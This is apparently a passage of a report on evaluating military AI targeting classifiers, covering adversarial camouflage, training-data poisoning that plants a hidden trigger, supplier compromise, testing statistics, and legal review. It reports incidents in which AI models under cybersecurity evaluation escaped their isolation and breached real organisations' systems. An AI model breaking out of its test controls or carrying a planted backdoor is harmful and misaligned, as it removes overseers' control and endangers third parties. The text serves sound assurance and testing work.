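The European Defence Agency's white paper is inconsistent about deception. One passage describes an enemy who covers missile batteries with vegetation overnight, so that an aircraft's detection software misses them the next day. Another treats odd paint on tanks as "a very remote concern" while military vehicles still have difficulty driving themselves across country without satellite navigation. That priority may be sensible for a driverless lorry, but the first appraisal of a targeting classifier should cover deception, because the enemy has every reason to hide from such software.

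Security specialists can put camouflage and decoys on a test range, and can use software such as IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox to generate altered images meant to mislead a model. Thales notes that harmful changes to an input may come from nature or from an attacker, so safety and security tests overlap, but appraisers should interpret the results differently. An average error rate is useful for judging the effect of rain, but less so for judging an attack, because an enemy will look for the one pattern that works and use it every time.

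Tampering with the training data is harder to detect. Someone with access to the data could teach the classifier to label any vehicle bearing a certain mark as civilian. The classifier would still pass ordinary tests because no test vehicle carries the mark. Appraisers need records of who handled the data and a way to confirm that the files haven't changed since. Even with both, they can't prove that a model contains no hidden behaviour of this kind.

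A compromised supplier could do the same before the buyer receives anything. The European Defence Agency lists dependence on foreign technology and on a single supplier as hazards, but doesn't want to ban every foreign component. It suggests a military could accept one if an independent monitor can detect unintended behaviour. The monitor would probably need its own source of information, such as radar, to catch the marked vehicles.

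### Sensors and hardware

The European Defence Agency treats a model and the processing immediately before and after it as one item, because testers can't verify the model by itself. A mistake in cropping or resizing the images can ruin a good model's results. At level 7, the agency therefore calls for dedicated checks that test the data directly for errors at various points in the pipeline. A drop in the classifier's performance would be a slow and unreliable sign that a camera has been sending corrupted images.

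Engineers usually develop a model on powerful computers, but the finished version may have to run on a small one inside a drone. They shrink it to fit by removing parts of the network or storing its numbers less precisely, which can change its answers. Thales therefore repeats the original tests on the final hardware and also measures memory use, power consumption and the longest time the model takes to respond. If the classifier takes two seconds with one vehicle in view and forty with a crowded market, its labels may be out of date in the scene where a mistake would endanger the most people.

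The system can then run in "shadow mode", receiving live data while nobody acts on its output. This shows how well it works with real data links and real operators' schedules, but not how operators behave when they depend on the output.

### Documents and failures

Appraisers need the operator's manual, the training course and the screen. They give these to operators who had no part in the project and watch them work through cases, including some outside the declared conditions. They are looking for limitations that the developers know about and the operators don't. A test report may state that the classifier is unreliable in snow, but operators won't learn this if the manual omits it and the screen shows the same red box in every season.

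Appraisers also deliberately make parts of the system fail. In an annex on measuring trustworthiness, the European Defence Agency suggests introducing errors and simulating attacks while recording delays, errors and deviations. For the invented chain, testers could cut the data link, freeze one camera or feed the classifier a map that is fifty metres out of line. A system that stops and raises an alarm is inconvenient, but less dangerous than one that keeps showing the last good picture as if it were live, which could get somebody killed.

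The European Defence Agency expects AI to shift some assurance from development to operation, because developers can't foresee enough of what will happen in use. Software can monitor the system as it runs and switch to a backup or to reduced functions. ECSS similarly recommends a "safety cage" to keep a machine-learning model's behaviour within safe limits. Appraisers have to test these protections too, including whether they trigger so often that operators turn them off.

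Many designers rely on a person as the final backup. The European Defence Agency advises against making people the only backup, and wants developers to study how they cope with boredom, fatigue, broken communications and failing technology. The appraisers should know whether the analyst could sort vehicles by hand if the classifier stopped at night, and how many she could manage.

### Who should appraise the system

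No single specialist would find all these defects. A machine-learning expert would look for leakage but might not know, as an experienced image analyst would, that local farmers carry irrigation pipes that resemble launch tubes. Safety engineers work out whom an error could hurt, while security specialists consider who might cause one deliberately. Human-factors specialists study whether the analyst can use the screen at the required pace. A lawyer may notice that the label "military" describes a type of vehicle, whereas the vehicle's legal status also depends on who is using it and for what.

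The European Defence Agency wants several kinds of stakeholder involved throughout design, and its white paper includes testers from the earliest stage. Testers can then see decisions that are hidden in the finished product, but they may also end up judging choices they recommended. It would be sensible for some appraisers to follow the development while others, who took no part in it, hold the secret test set and write the final judgment. The College of Policing leaves it to police forces to decide whether a tool is complex or risky enough to need independent experts. It is hard to see a good reason to do without them when a function could kill someone.

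### Access and closed models

In black-box testing, appraisers submit inputs and see only the outputs. They can still measure errors by subgroup, test how the algorithm handles rotated or damaged images, and check calibration if the outputs include confidence scores. The German company IABG, which contributed to the European Defence Agency's work, offers a testing kit that examines data, performance, robustness, explanations and uncertainty. According to the annex, black-box access is enough for most of its methods, although access to the model's internals can add detail.

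This helps a buyer with a reluctant supplier, but it has limits. The kit's data analysis needs data sets, and if the supplier withholds the training data, nobody outside can check it for leakage, labelling errors or tampering. With access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, appraisers can run the model on their own computers, search more efficiently for deceptive inputs that cause errors, and confirm that the version they tested is the version the unit receives. But the weights don't show where the training data came from, and nobody can determine a model's full behaviour by reading them.

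A closed model that runs on the supplier's computers is the hardest to appraise. The supplier could change it without telling the buyer, and every test image sent to it could reveal what the appraisers are looking for. The appraisers might be unable to send it secret images, and public images are a poor substitute because the model may have been trained on them. The College of Policing adds that a police force may be unable to correct a bias it finds if it can't access a third-party model's code.

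Buyers have the most leverage before they sign the contract. They can require a fixed version, notice of changes, a copy to run on their own computers, and supervised inspection of the training data at the supplier's premises. They can also collect new images after the model's training ends and keep them secret. If the supplier refuses all of these requirements, the appraisers can still report what they measured, but they should limit the approved use to what those measurements support, perhaps only pointing a second camera.

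### The test environment

Appraisers also need to examine the test environment. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed a security incident during a model evaluation that involved Hugging Face, a platform for sharing machine-learning models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, reports that models running with reduced safeguards in internal cybersecurity evaluations got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems.

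The disclosure led Anthropic to review its own past cybersecurity evaluations, and it reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The company blamed a "configuration error" that gave the models access to the open internet, according to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026). By the companies' own accounts, Anthropic's test environment lacked a barrier that the testers thought was there, while the earlier case involved barriers that failed.

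The models in these tests could act on computer systems, as agents do. An image classifier can't break into anything, but its test bench can still cause harm if someone has left it connected to the live target list, where an invented tank would look like a real one. For either kind of system, someone outside the test team should check every connection before the first trial. This check is more important when testers reduce a model's safeguards, which can help them see what it is capable of.

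Somebody with the authority to stop the tests should also watch the activity logs while they run. Anthropic's review came after the tests, which is too late to prevent damage. Outside help is also useful after an incident. OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike check its understanding of what the models had done, and arranged for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour. The appraisers must then decide which test results they can still use, because a model that reached real systems was no longer taking the test they designed.

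## How much testing supports a claim

Once appraisers know which test results they can use, they must judge how strong a claim those results support. A classifier that makes no mistakes in 50 trials may be excellent, but a mediocre one could also do this by chance.

### Counting trials without a failure

If a system fails in a fraction p of cases, it passes one trial with probability 1 − p and n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A system with a failure rate of 1 per cent has about a 60 per cent chance of passing 50 such trials in a row, so passing all 50 is only weak evidence that its failure rate is below 1 per cent.

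Testers therefore choose n so that a system with failure rate p would rarely pass. For confidence C, they want its chance of passing to be no more than 1 − C:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking natural logarithms gives the number of failure-free trials they need, rounded up:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

| Claimed failure rate | Trials at 95 per cent confidence | Trials at 99 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|
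| Below 10 per cent | 29 | 44 |
| Below 1 per cent | 299 | 459 |
| Below 0.1 per cent | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| Below 0.01 per cent | 29,956 | 46,050 |

At 95 per cent confidence, the number of error-free trials needed to support a claimed error rate is roughly three divided by that rate. Claiming a rate ten times lower requires ten times as many trials, whereas raising the confidence from 95 to 99 per cent requires only about 50 per cent more.

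Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that "95 per cent confidence" means a system worse than the claimed rate would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. This is easy to misread as a 95 per cent chance that a system that passed is good enough, but that chance also depends on how good the system was likely to be before the test. Suppose a supplier puts 20 versions of a classifier through the 299-trial test, and every version has a true failure rate of 1 per cent. The chance that at least one passes is about 64 per cent. A buyer who sees only the passing version's report can't tell that it passed by luck.

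Testers can still claim a failure rate below 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence if they see one failure, provided they planned in advance to run 473 trials and allow no more than one. If they instead plan 299 trials with no failures allowed, but extend the test to 473 when they see one, a system with a 1 per cent failure rate has almost an 8 per cent chance of passing at one point or the other. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a statistical bound that stays valid however often testers look at it. If developers repair the classifier after a failure, the safest course is to restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different version.

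### What counts as a trial

The formula assumes that the system doesn't change, that testers recognise every failure, that the trials are independent, and that the trials resemble operational use. Real tests often violate the last two assumptions.

Consecutive frames of drone video aren't independent trials, because a classifier that gets one picture of a parked lorry right will probably get the rest right too. In the worst case, it gets all the pictures from a flight right or all of them wrong, so 30,000 images from 40 flights count as only 40 trials, and a perfect score supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 7 per cent. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) accept that independence is at best an approximation for successive decisions by a driverless car's software.

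To resemble operations, the trials must also contain each kind of case about as often as the unit will meet it. The declared operating conditions list what may occur, but applying the formula also requires knowing how often. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that existing test cases often don't follow the distribution found in use. Even when they do, the trials may provide only weak evidence about any one condition. If a tenth of the 299 trials take place in snow, completing those 30 without a failure supports a claim that the failure rate in snow is below about 10 per cent. Supporting a claim of below 1 per cent in snow requires 299 trials in snow without a failure.

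Testing on many cases doesn't make up for a poor data set. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) discusses a cone detector that found 2,334 of 2,440 cones, or 95.66 per cent. With that many cases, the uncertainty from chance alone is less than one percentage point either way. The method adds further uncertainty because the assessors may not know how good the data set is. They have to judge how much to add, since it can't be calculated from the number of cones.

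The records also need to separate false alarms from misses. Salako and Muhammad imagine a safety monitor that makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two misses. If the log records only "four failures", an assessor has to guess the split. Salako and Muhammad show that even a guess meant to be cautious can produce a dangerously optimistic claim. Sometimes nobody knows whether a decision was a failure. If a monitor makes a car brake and there is no crash, that doesn't prove the braking was necessary. Similarly, if an analyst rejects a "military" label and nobody visits the vehicle, the unit never learns whether the label was correct.

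### Why most alerts can be wrong

Separate error rates are still not enough to predict how many alerts will be right. Suppose a third classifier in the invented surveillance chain detects 95 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilian ones. Of the day's 10,000 vehicles, 100 are military, so the classifier flags 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 civilian vehicles. Only 95 of its 590 alerts, about 16 per cent, are right.

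The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of vehicles that are military. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

share of alerts that are right = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

On a test set with equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles, 95 per cent of the same classifier's alerts would be correct. A supplier could truthfully report that figure to a unit for which only 16 per cent of alerts will be correct. In a quieter district, with ten military vehicles among 10,000, fewer than 2 per cent would be correct.

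Results are often presented as an ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as developers vary the classifier's threshold for raising an alert. Neither rate depends on the base rate, so the curve looks the same in every district and does not show the effect of different base rates. Salako and Muhammad warn that ROC curves can mislead when one class is much rarer than the other, and point to precision-recall curves as a complement.

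For nine in ten alerts to be right at the original base rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Showing that would take almost 3,000 civilian vehicles without one false alert, by the formula for failure-free trials. Showing a miss rate below 5 per cent takes 59 military vehicles without one miss, but a random sample of the district's traffic would need about 5,900 vehicles to include that many. Testers can sensibly add military vehicles to the test, provided they use the real base rate to predict how many alerts will be right.

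The unit can also change the base rate by using the classifier only where other intelligence suggests military activity. If one vehicle in ten there is military, about 68 per cent of alerts are right, with no change to the software. This would also reduce the work of checking alerts. But the commander then depends on the other intelligence being right about where to look.

### The Ukrainian test of AI-guided drones

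In September 2026, Ukrainian media reported that the country's defence ministry and Brave1, a defence innovation cluster, had tested AI-guided drones. *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, published by Censor.NET, describes the scenario. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and strike it without the pilot touching the controls. Seven companies took part, with up to three attempts each. A company passed if its drone hit the target at least twice, and the six that passed were recommended for procurement.

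A drone that hits with probability h passes with probability 3h² − 2h³. The pass mark treats drones of different quality as follows:

| True hit rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 22 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 78 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 97 per cent |

The test is good at removing drones that almost never hit, but a drone that hits half the time still has a 50 per cent chance of passing. The reports don't give each company's score. Even three hits in three would show only that a drone's hit rate is at least 37 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, because a drone with that rate has a 5 per cent chance of hitting all three times. For two hits and a miss, the lower bound is about 14 per cent.

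The results are slightly stronger evidence about the group than about any single drone. If all seven drones hit only half the time, six or more would pass in about one such test in sixteen. Most of them therefore probably hit more than half the time, but the pass list doesn't show which ones. To show that one drone hits more than 80 per cent of the time, its maker would need 14 hits in a row under the same assumptions.

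Those attempts would also have to resemble combat. A single scenario can't show how the drones perform in fog, under jamming or against a camouflaged vehicle. Because the pass mark counts only hits on the intended target, it can't be used to estimate how often a drone would lock onto a bus.

One defence of the test is that wartime screening serves a different purpose from certification. The ministry wanted to buy the most effective products as quickly as possible. LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026) reports that Brave1's strategic aim is to spread automatic guidance as widely as possible in the armed forces, which already use more than 70 models of AI-based systems for striking targets. A long trial could leave soldiers without a useful weapon for months, and testing every company in the same scenario is fairer than relying on the companies'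 own demonstrations. If the army buys small batches and records every attempt, it can soon learn more from use than from three flights.

This is a good argument for buying a drone that may miss an armoured vehicle in open country. It is much weaker for a drone that may hit the wrong vehicle, because the errors the army learns from would then harm civilians. The ministry stresses, in a statement carried in InternetUA's *Дрони з машинним зором* (2026), that a person decides on the use of force. That person still needs to know how reliable the guidance is once the pilot hands over control. The ministry also reports a tenfold rise since January in hits with AI guidance, but this doesn't show reliability without the number of attempts, because hits will also rise if the army launches more drones.

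### Why testing alone can't show very rare failures

When a failure must be extremely rare, confirming this by testing takes too many trials to be feasible. Butler and Finelli (1993) showed this for conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system, such as aircraft control software, that may fail in only one in a billion ten-hour missions. Its average time to failure would be about 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy continuously would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still expect to wait 114 years.

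They also examined two ways around the problem. One is to remove bugs one at a time and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair and on fewer than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

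Alternatively, separate teams can write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Testing can't establish independence. Butler and Finelli give an example in which shared failures are a thousand times more common than independence implies, yet 100 years of testing would probably reveal none. The same objection applies to multiplying the error rates of a classifier and an analyst who work from the same picture.

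Slow systems are an exception. Testers could show that a function meets Butler and Finelli's target in about 1.3 years if it receives one input a day in use and each test takes a tenth of a second. That assumes they can produce enough realistic inputs and immediately know the right answers, which is unlikely for recommendations to strike.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) made the same kind of calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show at 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars were no worse, developers would need 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the driverless cars' death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400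 years with the same hundred cars, because the estimate would require about 96 deaths.

In a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, Derek Jones called the 400-year figure "silly" because 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what evidence could justify letting a large fleet onto the roads. The miles that fleet then drives can show whether the decision was right, but they come too late to support it. Strigini is right about approval in advance, but Jones's arithmetic shows how quickly evidence can build up after deployment. A regulator could use that evidence to halt a fleet that turns out to be dangerous.

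A military system has fewer chances to build up such evidence. If the invented chain proposes a dozen strikes a day and its commander wants fewer than one in 100,000 proposals to be wrong, the formula requires almost 300,000 correct proposals in a row. That would take 68 years, and the enemy would have changed its vehicles long before then. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but notes that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way.

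### What simulation adds

Simulation can run thousands of trials overnight, including ones too dangerous to stage. The results apply to the real system only if it fails about as often in the simulator as it does in real use. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues propose checking this by comparing failure rates from real and simulated trials (*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, 2025).

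In one illustration, a driverless car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4 per cent) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25 per cent). The testers want to be 95 per cent confident that the real and simulated rates are within two percentage points of each other, but the data support only 83 per cent confidence. Doubling the number of simulated trials raises this to 91 per cent. The testers then improve the simulator, record 58 near misses in 2,000 new trials and just reach their target. After 50,000 more simulated trials, they estimate a near-miss rate of about 2.8 per cent, plus or minus about 0.15 points.

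That narrow margin applies to the simulator. The real rate could easily differ from the simulated one by a percentage point or more, because the comparison allowed a two-point gap and used only 500 real trials. A two-point tolerance would also be useless for a claimed rate of 0.1 per cent. When failures are rare, a small real sample will usually contain none, so even a simulator that leaves out the dangerous cases will appear to match it. Zhao and colleagues therefore want separate evidence that the simulator's physical models are sound. Even if the rates agree, the failures may have different causes, such as shadows in a simulated desert and dust in a real one.

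### What difficult scenarios add

Testers can run a set number of trials in each scenario instead of waiting for difficult cases to turn up. This often finds faults sooner, but not always. Suppose they have 1,000 trials and 20 scenarios, and the classifier has one fault, which affects 1 per cent of cases in one scenario. With 50 trials per scenario, they have about a 40 per cent chance of finding it. If they instead draw all 1,000 trials at random from operations, their chance is about 1 per cent when that scenario makes up a thousandth of operations, and 98 per cent when it makes up two-fifths.

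Testing every scenario doesn't show how much risk remains. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60 per cent of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years. Testers could find and fix many such faults with little effect on safety. To estimate the overall failure rate, they must weight each scenario's failure rate by its share of operations. If the classifier is wrong in 5 per cent of dusty cases and 1 per cent of clear ones, and a tenth of cases are dusty, the overall rate is 1.4 per cent. If an enemy learns to move in dust, so that three-fifths of cases are dusty, the rate rises to 3.4 per cent even though the classifier hasn't changed.

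Testers may also overlook a scenario altogether. Li and colleagues estimate the chance that the next trial will reveal a new kind of failure. Their idea comes from counting species. If a naturalist has seen many species only once, she has probably missed many others. They tried the method on records of AI coding agents, grouping the failures into 538 kinds. With perfectly labelled failures, the method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that the chance of a new kind in the next session was below 10 per cent. For a weapon, that would be a lot of testing for a modest assurance. The method also needs test tasks that match those in use or differ from them in a known way, and that condition fails if an enemy invents a new decoy after the test.

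### What earlier evidence adds

Testers usually know something about an algorithm before they test it, such as how carefully its developers worked, how similar systems have performed, or what checks surround it. Zhao and colleagues' 2020 work on driverless cars combines such evidence with test results, using what they call conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor only has to specify how confident she is, before testing, that the system meets a stated engineering goal. For the rest of her prior beliefs, the method assumes whatever would make the final claim weakest.

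Suppose she wants to claim that the classifier's failure rate is below p, and before testing has confidence g that it is no higher than a stricter goal, e. After n trials without a failure, the method gives this probability that the claim is true:

g(1 − e)ⁿ / [g(1 − e)ⁿ + (1 − g)(1 − p)ⁿ]

If the claim is 0.1 per cent, the goal is 0.01 per cent and she starts out 80 per cent confident, she needs 1,731 failure-free trials to reach 95 per cent confidence. If she starts at 50 per cent, she needs 3,270, more than the 2,995 from the simpler formula. These last two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because here 95 per cent is the probability that the claim is true, given her starting beliefs. But the example shows that prior evidence reduces the testing needed only when it is good. Strigini wrote in the mailing-list discussion that confidence after safe operation "depends heavily" on the confidence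 one can have before it.

For a learned classifier, 80 per cent is hard to justify. One possible basis is the share of similar systems, checked in similar ways, that turned out to be sound, but few armies have a long record of such systems. Confidence may be easier to justify for a simple safeguard around the classifier, such as a short conventional program that blocks any strike within 500 metres of a hospital on the map. Engineers can inspect every line and test the program's boundaries, which would give them good grounds for confidence before the trials begin. The program would still depend on the map and the target's reported position, and it would not protect a lorry driver on an open road.

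## The decision to field: argument, legal review and authority

Test results show how a system behaved on the test cases. An authority deciding whether to field the invented surveillance classifier also needs a reason to expect similar behaviour on the images the unit will collect. That reason belongs in the assurance case. If the classifier will help choose targets, the authority also needs a legal opinion.

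### A short assurance case for the classifier

Suppose the unit wants to use the classifier in one river valley. Its assurance case might contain these entries:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The classifier labels fewer than 1.5 per cent of civilian vehicles as military. |
| Conditions | Daylight, April to October, one valley, heights of 1,000 to 2,000 metres and one named software version. An officer with a second source of information approves each strike. |
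| Evidence | Testers from outside the project used 3,000 civilian vehicles, each filmed on a separate occasion. The classifier labelled 30 of them military. |
| Argument | The testers used the unit's software version, camera and data link. They chose vehicles to match a traffic count in the valley. Patrols identified each vehicle on the ground without seeing the classifier's label. |
| Remaining doubt | The test included few images taken after heavy rain and no enemy decoys. The traffic count is two years old. |

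A classifier that mislabelled 1.5 per cent of civilian vehicles would have only about a 1 per cent chance of making so few errors. The evidence comfortably supports the claim if the argument holds. Even if the claim is true, the classifier could still put almost 150 civilian vehicles a day on the military list, so the conditions include an officer with her own information. A full case would need separate claims about how many military vehicles the classifier misses and how many bad proposals the officer rejects.

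The argument has to cover every way the test might differ from operations. If the entry above left out the data link, for example, a reader couldn't tell whether the 3,000 test images were as blurred as the ones the unit will receive.

### How a complete file can support a false claim

Suppose fighting has driven people from their villages since the traffic count, and white pick-ups now make up half of the civilian traffic instead of about a tenth. In the earlier example, the classifier wrongly listed 3.3 per cent of white pick-ups and under 0.8 per cent of other civilian vehicles. With the new traffic, its overall error rate is about 2 per cent, and it puts about 200 civilian vehicles a day on the military list instead of 100.

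The claim is now false, although the test took place exactly as the file describes. The file lists the old traffic count as one doubt among several, with no indication of how much it could matter. A short calculation would have shown that the claim fails once white pick-ups exceed about 29 per cent of civilian traffic, a share the unit can easily check from its own images.

Reviewers can find such weaknesses by asking what could make the claim false even if all the evidence were true. Safety engineers call each answer a defeater. People who want the system approved are badly placed to think of defeaters, and an assurance case makes this worse because it is written to support a conclusion.

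In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, and all fourteen people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. It left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and a further 30 per cent unclassified. Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

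The argument is even harder to make for agents. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, including that the system's behaviour is repeatable and its objectives are stable. They concluded that agents weaken all eight. For instance, an agent that keeps a memory may behave differently next week even if nobody has updated it. They don't think current evidence can support broad claims about agents. With mature methods, it might support narrower claims, such as those about a tightly bounded mission or about limits that other software enforces while the agent runs. Where no evidence is available, they recommend making a named owner responsible for the uncertainty and setting conditions under which the approval expires.

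### The legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires states to check whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare are lawful. During their "study, development, acquisition or adoption", a state must determine whether the Protocol, or any other international law that binds it, would prohibit their use "in some or all circumstances".

The duty to review covers weapons a state buys as well as those it develops. A missile that another army has used for twenty years still counts as new for a state buying it. In its 2006 guide to these reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross also includes existing weapons modified in a way that alters their function. The Protocol leaves the procedure to each state and doesn't require it to publish the result. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and reviews weapons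 under its own policies.

Reviewers check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one bans blinding lasers. They also ask whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a specific military target. They judge the weapon in its expected use, so even after a favourable review, the commander must still assess whether each attack is lawful.

When lawyers review a rifle, they can leave the choice of target to the soldier who aims it. An AI targeting function makes part of that choice, so its error rates become legal evidence. If the later stages of the invented chain struck every vehicle on the classifier's list of 199, half of their targets would be civilian. It is hard to see how a lawyer could approve that. Inside a fenced military depot with no civilian vehicles, the same classifier might be acceptable. The words "in some or all circumstances"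 allow for such a conditional answer. But the law sets no maximum error rate, and lawyers can't set sensible conditions unless appraisers have measured errors separately under each one.

France repeats the legal review over a weapon's life, which suits software built by machine learning. A review during early study can stop an unlawful idea before anyone spends much money on it, but no error rates exist at that stage. Later reviews can use test results, then records from operations. However, repeated reviews take up lawyers' and engineers' time, and an army may be reluctant to give up a weapon it already depends on.

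### Whether targeting software needs a legal review

The recommendation software in the invented chain proposes targets but does not fire on them. Lawyers disagree about whether such software is a "weapon, means or method of warfare", terms that the Protocol does not define.

On a narrow reading, software that ranks information fits none of these categories, because it injures nobody and an officer is free to reject its proposals. Armies don't send binoculars, maps or intelligence summaries for legal review. Reviewing every database that a targeting officer consults would leave lawyers less time to review missiles.

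On a wider reading, a method of warfare includes how an army selects its targets, and therefore the software that shapes the selection. Otherwise, lawyers could approve a missile because an officer decides where to aim it, without examining the software that guides her decision. A 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks gives a possible example from the Iran war. An algorithm reportedly identified the target of a US strike that hit a school, the data were allegedly out of date, and the people overseeing it failed to catch the error. If these reports are right, the failure was in the targeting process, which a legal review of the missile alone would not have examined.

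The wider reading seems better when software determines which targets an officer sees, or when she has no other information to judge them by. Lawyers could then review the missile, the software and the approval procedure together, as one method of warfare. Maps and binoculars would still fall outside the review, but an army could not avoid it by buying the software and the missile under separate contracts.

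Americans are having a similar argument over Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. Under this policy, a weapon system is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, that officials still apply this definition mainly to drones and munitions, and that it should also cover the software that commands them. But they keep the words "without further intervention", so their definition would exclude software that sends every proposal to an officer, even if the officer approves them all. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them.

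According to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to envisage future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. If that changes, software that now counts as a decision aid could meet the directive's test for an autonomous weapon.

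### Who decides in the United States

The current directive, dated January 2023, requires testers to show that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons work as intended in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), trained operators must also be able to readily understand the weapon's interface, and their training and doctrine must explain what the weapon can and can't do on its own.

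Autonomous weapons also need a review by senior officials before development and again before deployment, according to DoD ManTech, a Department of Defense manufacturing programme. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The department's head of research joins them for the first and its head of acquisition for the second. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 text exempts supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles, if they fire at equipment and not at people.

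In the invented chain, the officer's approval may also remove the need for senior review. The directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. Such a weapon still needs testing and a legal review, but generally not the approval of the senior officials. This is reasonable if the officer actually selects the targets. If she accepts whatever appears on her screen, the army has given up a check before deployment and her approval adds very little protection in use.

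In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. A week later, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update. He asked how the department would reduce them if the new text sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgment over the use of force. Anyone examining an approval given after the deadline needs to check which version the officials applied.

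The president's memorandum directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to test, evaluate, verify and validate their AI systems. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 puts more weight on speed, treating moving too slowly as a greater risk than deploying imperfectly aligned systems. It aims to give the armed forces the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and sets up a board that can waive requirements not found in legislation. Thirty days may be enough to run tests that appraisers have already prepared, but it is too short to find out what a new model gets wrong in a use nobody has studied, let alone to collect new images from a river valley.

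The U.S. Congress has also required model assessments, but on a slower schedule. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act, requires the department to develop a standard assessment framework by 1 June 2027 and assess all its major AI systems by 1 January 2028. The framework must cover performance standards, documentation, testing procedures and security, with more demanding assessment for riskier uses.

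To count as "major", a system needs at least 500 users a year in the department, among other criteria. A targeting system with forty analysts would therefore be exempt from assessment, however many strikes it recommended, while a personnel system with thousands of users could be covered. The section also doesn't require a good result for a system to be used, so the department could assess a system, find it poor and keep using it, although the framework's rules on approval may eventually prevent this.

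Before any of these reviews, a project manager has to know what evidence to collect. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) followed an invented AI project and an invented conventional one through the department's procedure for buying software. They list about twenty documents that a project team may have to consult. The main procedure gave adequate direction on cybersecurity and modular software, but weak or no direction on controlling training data, tracing model versions or deciding when to retrain. Other documents filled some of these gaps, but project offices had to find and interpret them. Two offices could therefore collect quite different evidence about the same classifier and both reasonably think they had followed the rules.

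The next authorisation act may change some of this. The House Armed Services Committee listed an "Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework" in its draft for 2027. In the Senate, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) would write requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons into law, so the department could not change those requirements by itself. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), House and Senate staff were still negotiating the act on 17 November 2026, and the bills will expire if Congress doesn't pass a final version before 3 January 2027.

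### Who decides in Britain, France and Australia

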